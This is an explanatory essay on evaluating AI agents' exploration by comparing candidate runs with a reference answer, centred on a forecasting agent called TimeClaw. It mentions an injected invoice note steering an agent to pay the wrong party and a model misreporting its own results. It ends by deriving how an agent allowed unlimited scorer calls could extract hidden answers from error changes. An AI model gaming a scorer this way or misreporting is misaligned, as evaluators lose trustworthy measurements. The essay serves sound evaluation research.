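# Judging an agent's exploration by comparing its candidate runs with a reference answer

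## What does it mean to judge exploration after the fact?

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task by calling tools, such as a search engine, a code interpreter or a forecasting program, and choosing its next step based on what they return. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* similarly describes agents as working over many turns, changing the state of their environment and adapting to intermediate results. An agent can pick different tools for the same task, or use the same tools differently, so it can reach an acceptable result in many ways. Exploration means trying these alternatives. To judge it after the fact, an evaluator lets the agent finish several attempts and only then scores them against an answer the evaluator already has.

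### One task, two forecasts

A single example can illustrate most of the vocabulary. *TimeClaw* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents an agent for time series, which are data recorded at regular intervals. On one task, the agent received 14 days of hourly temperatures from a weather station (336 readings) and a text reporting hail and thunderstorm winds near the end of that period. It had to predict the next 72 hourly temperatures. It made two attempts, one using TimesFM and the other using Chronos-2, both general-purpose forecasting models, and each attempt produced a full 72-hour forecast.

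A *run* is one complete attempt at the task, including the tool calls, what the tools returned and the final output. Papers also call this an execution, a trajectory or a rollout, and Anthropic's guide calls it a trial. A *candidate* is a run that the agent makes in order to compare it with other runs on the same task instance. The task instance must be the same because one week's weather may be easier to predict than another's. Here both candidates started from the same 336 readings and forecast the same 72 hours. An *episode* consists of the candidates for one task instance, their scores and the system's record of them.

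A candidate is *task-valid* when its output meets the task's stated requirements. For this task, any list of 72 temperatures qualifies, even a very inaccurate one. The evaluator scores the output against the *reference answer*, which many papers call the ground truth. Here, the reference answer is the temperatures that the station later recorded. It exists because the storm reports date from July 2011, and the temperatures the agent had to predict were already in the archive.

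Anthropic's guide uses a similar phrase, "reference solution", for a known working output that passes all the graders, which proves the task is solvable. A programming task may have many such solutions, whereas the weather took only one course.

### Finishing a task and doing it well

Agents are usually scored by how many tasks they complete. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the task success rate as the primary measure. Each task scores 1 if the agent reached the goal and 0 if it did not, and the rate is the average of these scores. If the goal is a forecast of the right length, both temperature forecasts score 1, and the evaluator learns nothing about which tool to prefer. Liu and colleagues raise this objection to scoring numeric tasks by completion alone, and one of their examples uses stock prices. When asked for the next 33 hourly prices of a share, the Chronos-2 run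 returned 237.0 thirty-three times, which still counts as a valid forecast for the task. The competing TimesFM run sloped gently downward, and its average error was little more than half as large.

Putting a number on that difference takes an error measure, and two are standard. For $n$ observed values $y_i$ and predictions $\hat y_i$, the mean absolute error (MAE) and the root mean squared error (RMSE) are

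$$\text{MAE} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} |y_i - \hat y_i|, \qquad \text{RMSE} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} (y_i - \hat y_i)^2}.$$

MAE is the average size of the miss, ignoring its direction. RMSE squares each miss before averaging and takes the root at the end, which gives large misses extra weight. Take three invented hours and two invented forecasts:

| Hour | Observed | Forecast A | Miss of A | Forecast B | Miss of B |
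|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 21 | 1 | 20 | 0 |
| 2 | 22 | 23 | 1 | 22 | 0 |
| 3 | 24 | 25 | 1 | 26 | 2 |

Forecast A has an MAE of (1 + 1 + 1)/3 = 1 and an RMSE of √(3/3) = 1. Forecast B has an MAE of (0 + 0 + 2)/3 ≈ 0.67 and an RMSE of √(4/3) ≈ 1.15. So B is better by MAE and A by RMSE, on the same three hours. Both forecasts fit a rule in EUMeTrain's *Mean Absolute Error (MAE) and Root Mean Squared Error (RMSE)*, a lesson for weather forecasters: RMSE is never smaller than MAE, and the two are equal only when all the misses are the same size.

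Hodson (2022), in *Root-mean-square error (RMSE) or mean absolute error (MAE)*, argues that neither measure is inherently better. RMSE is right when errors follow a normal distribution (the bell curve), and MAE is right when they follow a Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and more frequent extreme values. An evaluator comparing candidates should therefore choose a measure before seeing any scores, since otherwise a preference for one candidate could determine the choice.

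In the temperature example, the choice makes no difference. The TimesFM run had an MAE of 1.585 degrees and an RMSE of 2.277, compared with 1.821 and 2.450 for the Chronos-2 run. For that station and those three days, TimesFM's error was about 13% lower by MAE and 7% lower by RMSE.

Liu and colleagues turn the error into a score by flipping its sign. If $\hat y_k$ is the output of candidate $\pi_k$ on task instance $x$, and $y^*$ is the reference answer, its quality is

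$$q(\pi_k; x) = -\mathcal{L}(\hat y_k, y^*),$$

where $\mathcal{L}$ is the error measure for that type of task. The preferred candidate is the task-valid one with the highest $q$: here −1.585 beats −1.821. Such a score ranks candidates within one episode and does little else. An error of 1.585 degrees and an error of 2.873 in a share price have different units, and averaging them would be meaningless.

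A stricter yes/no score, which counts a forecast as a success only if its MAE is below some limit, separates the two temperature forecasts only when that limit is between 1.585 and 1.821 degrees. Both forecasts pass with a limit of 2 degrees, and both fail with a limit of 1.5. No single limit will fall between the two forecasts' MAEs for every station and season, but the direct comparison doesn't need a limit.

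Some tasks have yes/no answers, which makes the difference between valid and good simpler. In another of Liu and colleagues' weather examples, the agent had to label the coming temperature trend. One candidate answered "decreasing" and the other "increasing". Both labels are allowed, so both runs were task-valid, but only the first matched the reference answer. If both had answered "decreasing", comparing them with the reference answer could not have ranked them.

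It would also have missed any difference in how they got there. *Beyond the Final Answer* (2025) makes this criticism of agent evaluation in general. If the evaluator scores only the answer, two agents that return the same answer look equally good, even if one of them made needless tool calls or invented facts along the way. Scoring against the reference answer gives more detail than recording whether a run finished, but it still measures only the output.

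### Why the scoring waits until the runs are over

The agent finishes each forecast before it is scored so that the score cannot influence the forecast. If the agent could check its forecast against the recorded temperatures halfway through, it could adjust its numbers toward them, and a low error would then show that the agent had access to the answer, not that TimesFM forecasts well. TimeClaw's instructions therefore reserve the scoring tools for "post-hoc validation", and the system removes those tools when the agent later works on test tasks. Scoring afterward protects only the runs that have already ended. If the agent began a third forecast after seeing the first two scores, it would start with information from the answer.

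All agents get some feedback during a run, since every tool result is feedback of a kind. A summary of the daily cycle over the last 14 days, for example, is fair evidence for any forecaster. Feedback on whether the work is *right* is different, because it makes the agent's exploration harder to judge. *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (Li, Ming and colleagues, 2026) tested a version in which a stronger model, GPT-5, checked an agent's work and the agent revised its approach. Scores rose, most clearly on coding tasks, although they still levelled off or fell as the runs grew longer. This may be a good way to get a better answer, but the final output mixes the agent's own choices with the checker's help.

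An agent can also make several complete runs and choose among them without a reference answer. A forecaster predicting the next 72 hours is always in this position. Li and colleagues tested ten models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on search, coding, reasoning and tool-use tasks. Going from one run to four raised the chance that at least one run was correct by roughly half. The agents then chose an answer by judging each run separately, by comparing runs in pairs and keeping the better one, or by majority vote. With all three methods, they chose a correct answer less often than their runs contained one, and sometimes more runs led to worse choices. Using GPT-5 as an outside judge generally produced worse results than letting the models judge their own work.

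The result for separate judgments is the hardest to interpret because Li and colleagues measured how often a model recognised its correct runs, which is not quite the same as selecting the best one. The pairwise result doesn't have this problem because it counts whether the selected run was correct.

*When and How Much to Imagine* (2026) puts figures on a similar gap. With five candidates per question on a test of visual and spatial reasoning, GPT-4o's accuracy depended on how the final choice was made:

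| Way of choosing among five candidates | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| At random | 70.0% |
| Vote over the candidates' answers | 75.3% |
| A model scores each candidate | 77.3% |
| Success if any candidate is correct | 88.0% |

The model's scoring closed about 41% of the gap between random choice and the best possible choice. Newer models have since overtaken GPT-4o and GPT-5, but the gap remains. *Self-Designed Evaluators and Warm Memory for Long-Horizon Agents* (September 2026) still finds that the room for improvement lies in selecting among attempts, not in generating them.

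Comparison with a reference answer belongs in the bottom row of that table. It identifies the agent's best candidate, which is often better than the one the agent would have submitted. An evaluator who reports the best candidate's score as the agent's performance therefore overstates what a user would get.

### Measuring an agent and teaching it

People compare runs to measure how well an agent explores or to find lessons that will help it on later tasks.

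For measurement, the score of the best candidate is not enough, because an agent with one excellent habit can do well without exploring at all. Researchers have therefore looked for measures that separate exploration from success. *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore* does this by planting the solution to a task in the agent's surroundings, for example as a file in its working directory. *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore* (2026) then counts how often the agent comes across the solution, how often it does anything with it, and how often it completes the task. If $c$ out of $n$ attempts came across the solution, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts does so is

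$$\text{discovery@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k},$$

averaged over tasks. With five attempts of which two found the file, discovery@2 is 1 − 3/10 = 0.7. The three attempts that found nothing are part of the calculation, and leaving them out would push the figure to 1.

*Look Before You Leap* (2026) uses "exploration" more loosely, to mean roaming an environment without a task. Agents had up to 100 steps to gather whatever information seemed useful. The evaluation measured how many preset checkpoints they covered and how much their exploration improved the success rate on later tasks. The same small model, Qwen3-4B, always carried out the later tasks, so differences in improvement came from the exploration and not from the skill of the model using its results. Poor exploration sometimes made later performance worse.

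A lesson, by contrast, is an account of what to do next time. After the temperature episode, TimeClaw recorded advice to prefer TimesFM for similar hourly series with a strong daily cycle and storms nearby, and to keep Chronos-2 as a second opinion. *Ask Only When Needed* (2026) has a model compare a better and a worse run on the same task, find where they diverge, and write a reusable rule that captures why the better continuation succeeded. *Unified Context Evolution for LLM Agents* (2026) instructs the model differently depending on which runs succeeded. If some succeeded and others failed, the model looks for the earliest decision that separated them. If it has only successes, it looks for the less obvious choices they shared. A coarse score causes problems here too, because if only finishing counted, both temperature forecasts would be successes, and the model would look for what they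 had in common instead of what separated them.

The two purposes can require different records. Measurement needs every run, including the dull and failed ones, with its score and enough detail for someone else to check the count. A lesson works better when it is short, and some of the information an evaluator needs would make it worse. *Ask Only When Needed* forbids its model to explain why a failed attempt failed, so that the stored entry contains only what to do. TimeClaw keeps both kinds of record. Its raw notes contain the forecasts, the errors and the traces of the candidates, and they are kept out of the prompts for later tasks. The rules in those prompts come from a cleaned version with the answers removed. The 72 recorded temperatures would not help an agent forecasting for another station, and they would give away the answer if the same task were repeated.

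## How does one episode run, from branching to the recorded lesson?

TimeClaw runs the same loop on every task instance in its exploration corpus, a set of practice tasks with known answers. Liu and colleagues call the stages Explore, Compare, Distill and Reinject. The language model's weights don't change, so the agent can learn only through text that the system adds to later prompts.

### Branching, filtering and scoring

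The main agent starts an episode with any rules from earlier episodes on the same kind of task, so episodes late in the corpus start differently from early ones. It also receives the task description and a statistical profile of the series, covering its trend, any anomalies, and how closely each value follows the ones before it. It then spawns sub-agents, each of which attempts the whole task on its own branch.

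Each branch gets the same prompt with its own goal and tool hint. In the temperature episode, each hint named the forecasting model to build on. The tool library also holds older statistical methods such as ARIMA, tools that detect trends and anomalies, and tools that extract keywords or sentiment from news articles. The instructions call for at least two distinct branches in the first round. The system also temporarily hides some of the tools the agent has used most on that task, so that the agent doesn't keep choosing the same ones.

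When the branches have finished, the system sorts out which outputs it can compare. Write $\Pi(x)$ for all the candidates on task instance $x$. The system keeps the task-valid ones,

$$\Pi_{\text{valid}}(x) = \{\pi_k \in \Pi(x) : \hat y_k \text{ is task-valid}\},$$

scores each of them by its quality $q$, the error with its sign flipped, and prefers the one with the highest score:

$$\pi^*(x) = \underset{\pi_k \in \Pi_{\text{valid}}(x)}{\arg\max}\; q(\pi_k; x).$$

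Because the filter comes before the score, an output in the wrong form can't win by having numbers close to the target. The argmax shows which approach is better only if at least two candidates pass the filter. If only one passes, TimeClaw stores that run as evidence without a comparative signal, and if none pass, it stores a failure.

### The two forecasting episodes

Liu and colleagues print the traces of both forecasting episodes from the previous section. These are the errors that the scoring tool returned, including the mean absolute percentage error (MAPE), which expresses each miss as a percentage of the true value:

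| Task | Measure | TimesFM run | Chronos-2 run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature, 72 hours | MAE | 1.585 | 1.821 |
| | RMSE | 2.277 | 2.450 |
| | MAPE | 7.765% | 9.105% |
| Share price, 33 hours | MAE | 2.873 | 5.336 |
| | RMSE | 3.743 | 6.465 |
| | MAPE | 1.241% | 2.322% |

In the temperature episode, both forecasts had a sensible daily cycle. The Chronos-2 forecast moved mostly in quarter-degree steps and stayed warmer than the TimesFM forecast while the air cooled after the storm. The stored advice to prefer TimesFM comes from this episode.

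In the share-price episode, the agent had 134 hourly prices and a news article that mentioned strong past earnings but rated the share only a "hold". The TimesFM run produced a path falling from 236.9 to 230.8. The Chronos-2 run produced a flat line at 237, so its MAE of 5.336 is the average distance of the real price from 237. TimesFM won with a score of −2.873 against −5.336, a much wider margin than in the weather case. Still, a flat line is a reasonable forecast for a share price, and it would have won if this share had stayed near 237 for those 33 hours.

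The evidence from this episode doesn't fully support its recommendation. The recommended approach is "a foundation forecast path like timesfm2_forecast", meaning a forecast from a large pretrained model, but Chronos-2 is also a large pretrained model. The recommendation also includes the instruction to "treat the news as a light contextual prior". Each branch's recorded tool chain consists of one forecasting model applied to the prices, so the episode included no comparison between a run that relied on the news and one that didn't.

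### From a summary to a stored rule

At the end of an episode, the agent writes a summary with the winner, an insight and a recommendation. A language model can misreport its own results, so the system makes the summary's winner, tool chain and wording match the scores in the trace. It then saves a note if the trace contains at least one score against the reference answer. The note holds the task, a compact version of the series, the names of the winning tools, the traces and any errors. The system adds to these notes but never rewrites them.

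After every ten new notes on a task, a language model uses the recommendations in the cleaned notes to revise that task's list of rules, which can hold at most 30. Liu and colleagues explored 300 samples per task. If every sample produced a note, each list went through 30 revisions, and a full list would have one rule for every ten episodes. The system then uses the rules to write short operating procedures and guidance on when to use each tool. When the agent later faces a test task, the system selects the rules, guidance and procedures that seem relevant to that sample.

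One published test example shows how much a rule can differ from the advice of a single episode. The agent again had to forecast 72 hourly temperatures at the same weather station as before, with hail and thunderstorm winds near the end of the record. The guidance in its prompt favoured a third model, Sundial, for series with a strong daily cycle and an unusually warm or storm-distorted last reading. The prompt also included rules to keep a believable daily rhythm and to treat storm reports as a short-lived influence. The agent ran Sundial and TimesFM, decided that the Sundial forecast fitted the guidance better, and submitted it. Its MAE was 1.687 degrees. Liu and colleagues don't give the error of the TimesFM forecast, so it is unclear whether the newer advice was an improvement.

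### What the stored rules were worth

The evaluation used 17 tasks from MTBench, a benchmark that pairs financial and weather series with text. Seven tasks require numbers, such as future prices or temperatures, and ten require a label or a multiple-choice answer. During the tests, the agent could not create branches or add to its rules. TimeClaw had the best result on 27 of the 30 reported metrics. The three exceptions were all 30-day finance measures. Five of the language models in the comparison had a lower error than TimeClaw in predicting MACD, a momentum indicator. Four did better than TimeClaw on the other two measures, which test whether the agent can judge how news relates to price movements.

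The 27 wins are less decisive than they sound, because many of the 30 metrics are paired measures of the same forecasts and four of the wins are by less than 1%. For example, TimeClaw's error in predicting minimum temperatures was 10.507, against 10.530 for GPT-5.4. Liu and colleagues give no confidence intervals and advise caution about small differences. The averages for numeric tasks also leave out forecasts with errors above a limit set by the benchmark. The competitors are all general language models. The comparison doesn't include another agent with forecasting tools, or a baseline that always uses TimesFM, so it can't show whether TimeClaw did better because it learned well or because it started with good tools.

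The ablations, in which Liu and colleagues remove part of the system and test what remains, deal with that problem on four of the tasks. They compare GPT-5.4 on its own, the agent with tools but no stored experience, and the full system:

| Task | GPT-5.4 alone | With tools | With tools and experience | Share of the gain due to experience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7-day weather forecast (squared error, lower is better) | 14.197 | 13.058 | 10.719 | 67% |
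| 7-day news–price correlation (accuracy) | 0.448 | 0.564 | 0.580 | 12% |
| Long weather questions (accuracy) | 0.580 | 0.596 | 0.664 | 81% |
| 7-day share-price trend (accuracy) | 0.569 | 0.663 | 0.696 | 26% |

Stored experience helped on all four tasks, but on the two finance tasks most of the improvement came from the tools. A smaller test on two weather tasks removed the higher-level rules but kept the tool-use routines. On the 14-day forecast, the RMSE was 4.581 for GPT-5.4 alone, 3.973 with the routines, and 3.753 with both the routines and the rules. Accuracy on short-range temperature trends was 42.3%, 43.7% and 47.9% for the same three setups. For weather, at least, the rules seem to help beyond what the tool-use routines provide.

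Liu and colleagues write that they kept the exploration corpus separate from the test samples and that no weather station appears in both. But the exploration episode about the July storm and the later Sundial forecast have the same station code, and their file names differ only in the sample number. The printed examples may not come from the runs that produced the reported scores. If they do, some of the gain on weather tasks could come from familiarity with a station, which would not carry over to a new one.

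### The missing test of comparison

None of the ablations isolates the effect of comparison, the central step in the scheme. The version without experience removes every stored rule, including some that could be found without comparison. In the published examples, one rule is to apply a ±0.5 threshold already given in the task description, and another is to return the number of prices requested in the prompt. To measure what comparison contributes, the system would have to write rules from single runs, or from several runs without their scores, to see how much worse the agent then performs. Liu and colleagues tried neither test, nor did they vary the minimum number of candidates or the budget of 300 samples.

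No independent replication seems to have appeared by December 2026. *Harnessing Generalist Agents for Contextualized Time Series* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) describes a different system that is also named TimeClaw. The most useful evidence comes from other agents that learn in a similar way.

The closest is FASE, a forecasting agent that Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe in *Self-Evolving Time-Series Forecasting Agents with Episodic Memory and Online Policy Learning*. For every forecast, the agent picks one of six tools, and the system runs the other five in the background on the same data. The system scores all six once the true values arrive. The agent therefore learns how its choice compared with every alternative, whereas in TimeClaw it learns only about the branches it spawned. FASE uses the scores in later forecasts through a memory of similar past cases and a small neural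 network that ranks the tools.

Wang and colleagues tested FASE on 29 dataset configurations, measuring error on a scale where repeating the last season's values scores 1. Without any feedback, the agent scored 0.758, worse than using Chronos-2 every time (0.752). The memory alone reduced the error to 0.683, the ranking network alone to 0.687, and the two together to 0.679. The best single forecasting model scored 0.728. FASE's advantage over the agent without feedback grew from 3.8% after 25 forecasts to 8.6% after 500, mostly within the first 100.

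This is good evidence that scores for several tools on the same instance can teach an agent to choose among them. It doesn't show that the agent needs the scores of the tools it passed over, because no version learned only from the score of the tool it picked. FASE also has an easier task than TimeClaw because its feedback comes from the dataset it is forecasting. It processes one series after another, so feedback from a series it has already processed can include dates later than the forecast it is making.

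The same experiment gives little support to the advice to prefer TimesFM. Across the 29 configurations, TimesFM 2.5 scored 0.753, almost the same as Chronos-2, though TimeClaw's trace used the older TimesFM 2.0. In *LiveHouse-TS* (2026), a benchmark that ranks twelve forecasting methods, Chronos-2 is ahead of TimesFM on weather series by percentage error, with average ranks of 5.83 and 7.67. On air quality, TimesFM is second and Chronos-2 third by RMSE. Percentage error is an awkward measure for temperatures, which can be close to zero, so the weather ranking deserves only modest weight. An agent would gain little from a general preference for either model. It would gain more from learning which model suits which series, but it can't learn that from one episode.

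*SciToolAgent-Evo* (Tang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to an ablation of comparison itself. Its agent chains together tools for chemistry, biology and materials science. The agent first runs each training task once. If that run succeeds, the system stores its chain of tools as a reusable skill. If it fails, the agent makes three more runs with more randomness. If one of these succeeds, a language model finds where the failed and successful runs diverge, explains the failure, and writes advice on choosing tools. The advice therefore comes only from comparing runs, and the training skills come from single successful runs.

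Removing the advice lowered overall accuracy by 1.57 points, from 67.22% to 65.65%, and removing the skills lowered it by 3.23. These figures appear to measure how well the agent chose its tools rather than how often its answers were right, since the full system's numbers match its tool scores at three of the four difficulty levels. The tool score had a standard deviation of 0.74 points across three repetitions of the main experiment, so the 1.57-point loss is probably real but small. The loss may also understate how much comparison can help forecasting, because Tang and colleagues contrast only failures with successes, while TimeClaw can also learn from two successes of different quality.

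TimeClaw also adds new rules to the agent's prompts without testing them first. *TimeEvo* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) shows why this could matter, though it didn't test TimeClaw itself, which it cites as earlier work. In one experiment, a time-series agent reviewed and revised its own answers once. It corrected 49 wrong answers and made 56 correct ones wrong, yet the overall score changed by less than one point. Liu and colleagues report only averages for TimeClaw, so readers can't tell how many correct answers its rules made wrong while raising the overall score.

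TimeEvo, which builds new analysis tools for itself, has a check against this. The agent answers the same held-out questions with and without a proposed update, and the system counts the answers the update fixed, $h$, and those it harmed, $m$. Under the stricter of two admission rules, the update passes only if

$$h - m > 1.96\sqrt{h + m}.$$

Three fixes with no harm fail the test, since 1.96 × √3 is about 3.39, while four fixes with no harm just pass. A looser rule can admit some updates that fail this test. When Yang and colleagues switched the check off for one model on an anomaly-detection task, the agent ended 1.25 points below its starting score, compared with 16.25 points above it when the check was on. TimeClaw could apply the same test to its rules, using practice tasks held back from exploration.

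## What makes a run valid, what can the reference answer settle, and who may see it?

TimeClaw can easily check the form of a temperature forecast before scoring it. For an agent that pays invoices or changes bookings, someone first has to write down what the task requires, and that person's choices can determine which runs pass.

### The gate before the score

In *What Counts as the Same Task?*, Shahriyar, Barton and colleagues (2026) write such requirements as a program, which they call an executable task contract. They study attacks on agents, so their contracts check altered versions of a task, not runs. Suppose an agent must pay an invoice to payee A, and an attacker adds a note telling it to pay B. The correct payee is still A, so the altered task is a fair test of the original. If the invoice itself now names B, the task has changed, and an agent that pays B has done nothing wrong.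 Before any agent runs, the contract checks that the altered task is well formed, that the evaluators allow the edit, that the facts and outcome defining the task are unchanged, and that an accepted route can still complete it.

A poor gate can change a result without any agent behaving differently. Shahriyar and colleagues scored the same stored runs under several gates. One gate admitted any well-formed altered task whose text was close to the original on an automatic similarity measure. Under that gate, attacks on the small model Mistral-7B seemed to succeed on all 64 tasks. Adding the contract cut the count to 26, because every success on the other 38 tasks came from an altered task with different facts. The similarity gate had also rejected 367 of the 640 valid attacks, and using the contract alone gave a count of 48. Episodes need the same care, because all candidates in an episode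 must share one task instance.

An evaluator might hope to skip the contract and simply replay a saved solution. Shahriyar and colleagues tried this on 16 small tasks, each with a main route to the outcome and an approved backup:

| Version of the task | Cases | Saved solution works | Valid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 16 | 16 | 16 |
| Harmless note added | 16 | 16 | 16 |
| Main route disabled | 16 | 0 | 16 |
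| Main route renamed | 16 | 0 | 16 |
| Both routes disabled | 16 | 0 | 0 |
| Extra recipient also accepted | 16 | 16 | 0 |

All 48 successful replays proved that an agent could still reach the original outcome. The 48 failed replays didn't prove that the task had become impossible. In 32 of them the backup route still worked, and only an exhaustive search showed that the other 16 tasks were impossible. A successful replay doesn't prove that the task is unchanged either, since the tasks in the last row had a new definition of success and the saved solution still worked. Shahriyar and colleagues built these cases on purpose, so the proportions don't indicate how often replay misleads in practice.

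The contract also depends on who writes it. Shahriyar and colleagues judged 192 altered tasks under three contracts. One that accepted only the main route admitted 64 tasks, one that accepted either route admitted 80, and a deliberately bad one that ignored the recipient admitted 128. For judging exploration, the narrow contract is the more worrying mistake because it rejects the runs that exploration is supposed to find.

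Sometimes the requirements contradict each other. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2026) found this in AssistantBench, a benchmark of web research tasks. The benchmark required agents to return a blank if they couldn't find the information, but the software around the agent required them to return an answer and set a separate field to "false". Some agents therefore explained why they were abstaining, and the benchmark scored the explanation as an answer. The output alone isn't enough to determine whether those runs were valid.

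### The goal and the rest of the contract

Many evaluations check only whether the agent reached its goal. Gao (2026), in *AGENTEVAL*, compared this with a check of the full contract, which can also cover permissions, side effects and when the agent must ask for clarification. On 30 complete runs, both checks passed the same 23. The goal-only check failed the other seven, while the full check failed two and left five unresolved. In those five, the agent had reasonably asked for clarification but received no trusted reply, so nobody could say what document it should have produced.

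People usually worry about the opposite error, where an agent reaches its goal by breaking a rule. None of these 30 runs shows it, but Gao's second study comes closer. It covered 192 runs on a shop's customer-service requests and checked whether the agent had processed a product return correctly. The agent did so in 187 runs, but only 177 passed the benchmark's own check of the whole request. In the other ten, the agent completed the return but failed something else. In one, it returned a thermostat but never changed a separate order for a mouse as the customer wanted. A gate that checked only the return would admit all ten to the comparison.

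The full check has to look at what happened, not only at what the agent tried. In one of Gao's runs, the agent tried to close a support ticket under the wrong name. The system refused and nothing changed, so the agent used the right name and closed the ticket. Gao's check passes this run, which seems right, although an evaluator studying how carefully agents work would want the refused attempt recorded.

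### A forecast of the wrong length

The temperature task calls for 72 values. In TimeClaw's final tests, however, the evaluation follows the benchmark's convention and interpolates a forecast of any other length to match the target's length, then scores it. Liu and colleagues don't say how many forecasts needed this.

A small invented case shows what stretching can do. The target is six hourly temperatures. One forecast contains only two values, 10 and 20. Another contains five values, each exactly right for its hour, and omits the sixth. Straight-line interpolation turns them into these:

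| Hour | Observed | Two values, stretched | Five values, stretched |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 12 | 12 | 11.6 |
| 3 | 14 | 14 | 13.2 |
| 4 | 16 | 16 | 14.8 |
| 5 | 18 | 18 | 16.4 |
| 6 | 20 | 20 | 18 |

The two-value forecast now has an MAE of 0, and the forecast that was right about every hour it covered has an MAE of 1. The problem is worse with real temperatures, because stretching 48 hours to 72 turns a 24-hour cycle into one of about 36 hours. A flat line keeps the same values at any length.

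Such a run isn't valid by TimeClaw's definition, since its output doesn't meet the requirement. Interpolation allows it to be scored, but on a forecast the agent never made. This is defensible as a benchmark convention because language models can easily miscount when they write long lists of numbers, and every method gets the same treatment. It is harder to defend during exploration, when the system can run the branch again. Liu and colleagues describe the interpolation for the final tests and don't say whether it also applies during exploration. If it does, a run could win a comparison because interpolation happened to move its forecast closer to the reference answer.

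Strict validity rules can also exclude good answers. In *Labels, Sources and Routes*, Satla and Nagaraj (2026) counted a response only if it contained a complete, machine-readable answer from the permitted options. Of 132,750 responses, 83,143 (63%) passed. Some of the rest may have contained a good choice in the wrong format. An evaluator can exclude fewer of these by accepting harmless variations in format, as Satla and Nagaraj did. For example, an evaluator can remove stray text around 72 numbers, but filling in missing numbers would alter the answer itself.

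### What a match can settle

A numeric reference answer can rank any two forecasts with different errors, but many calculation benchmarks accept any answer within a tolerance. *MedPhysBench* (2026), a test of medical physics calculations, lists two limitations of this approach: the grader misses errors smaller than the tolerance, and a passing answer can contain errors that cancel out. Ranking by error removes the tolerance, but a forecast can still be close for bad reasons, such as errors that cancel out.

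Labels can hide which forecast was closer. In one of TimeClaw's finance episodes, the agent had to choose a range for a share's future return. One candidate forecast a rise of 0.98% and answered "−2% to +2%", which was correct. The other forecast 3.94% and answered "+2% to +4%", which was wrong. The candidate with the correct label also had the closer forecast here, but that isn't guaranteed. If the share had risen by 1.9%, a forecast of −1.9% would have got the right label despite missing by 3.8 points, while a forecast of 2.1% would have got the wrong one despite missing by only 0.2. An evaluator who has the underlying numbers should keep them alongside the labels.

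In some tasks, no answer is better than another. Satla and Nagaraj asked models to pick one of four meaningless codes: ZK, MP, RV and QT. One version of Cohere's Command model chose RV in 47 of 48 usable responses. In all 50 of its responses, Grok 3 chose whichever code came first, which was RV 11 times. If an evaluator had used RV as the reference answer, Command would have scored 98% and Grok 3 22%, a meaningless difference. Satla and Nagaraj instead compared the choices with an even split, which measures habit, not correctness.

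Tasks with many right answers, of which the reference lists only a few, fall between these extremes. Even a single answer can be written in several forms. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a problem about the tension in a rope around three balls. The automatic grader gave GPT-5.6 Sol zero for answering $P/(3\sqrt{6})$, which equals the reference answer, $\sqrt{6}P/18$.

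Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *TheoPhysEval*, avoided most such trouble by supplying values for the symbols and asking for a number. Their test has 50 unpublished research problems in theoretical physics. After the final runs, they found that two problems had left a convention open, so more than one number could be right, and they widened the answer key to accept the conventions used in those runs. That was fair to the agents they had tested, but a later agent that chose another legitimate convention would still fail.

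So an answer that matches a sound reference set is right, but one that doesn't match may only be missing from the set. Replay has the same asymmetry. Where the task allows it, a better reference describes the outcome rather than the solution. Shahriyar and colleagues' payment check compares the account, amount, currency and record with the trusted invoice, so it can accept a payment by either approved route. Writing such a check for an essay or a business plan is much harder, and Shahriyar and colleagues name open-ended tasks as a limit of their method.

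### When the reference answer is wrong

Chandra and colleagues found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of the 50 problems when it could search the web. They had initially marked several more of its answers wrong, but the specialists who contributed those problems later found subtle mistakes in their own solutions. Every corrected solution matched Astra's answer. No agent solved the remaining problem, whose intended solution relies on a loose reading of the question.

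Ansari and colleagues made a larger check of this kind. Physicists reviewed questions from six existing benchmarks and decided whether each apparent failure was the fault of the model, the grader or the question. In three benchmarks built from public exercises, they blamed the model in only 4 of 152 cases. The reviewers looked only at questions that GPT-5.6 Sol had failed on every attempt, where bad questions are concentrated, so this result doesn't estimate how many reference answers are wrong overall. The effect on scores is clearest for CMT-Benchmark, a set of 50 questions on the theory of materials. After the reviewers repaired 29 questions or their answers and dropped one, GPT-5.6 Sol's accuracy rose from 61.0% to 87.2% with the same grader.

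Simple tasks have wrong keys as well. Satla and Nagaraj corrected two date answers among 60 public reasoning questions before they tested anyone.

Besides lowering a score, a wrong reference answer can mislead the system about an episode. If two candidates give different labels, the system can prefer the bad run and write a lesson from it. Reviewing surprising failures, as Chandra and colleagues did, catches some of these errors, but not the ones where a run happens to match the wrong answer, because nobody has a reason to look. Another check that takes little effort is to look for episodes in which candidates that used different tools agree with one another and disagree with the reference answer. The candidates could all share a mistake, but a person should review such an episode before the system writes a lesson from it. Recorded temperatures are less prone to this problem than worked solutions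 because they come from an instrument rather than someone's derivation, although instruments fail too.

### Who may use the scorer

During exploration, TimeClaw's main agent calls the scoring tool directly, passing in a candidate's forecast and getting back the errors. The prompt says that the tool is "not for solving the task itself", but this is only an instruction, and Liu and colleagues describe no limit on the number of calls.

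A limit matters because every score carries some information about the answer, and enough scores give all of it away. One of the errors that the tool returns is the mean squared error (MSE), which is the RMSE before taking the root. Suppose the agent takes a forecast of $n$ values, raises the value $\hat y_i$ by an amount $\delta$, and leaves the others alone. The MSE then changes by

$$\Delta = \frac{2\delta(\hat y_i - y_i) + \delta^2}{n}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad y_i = \hat y_i - \frac{n\Delta - \delta^2}{2\delta}.$$

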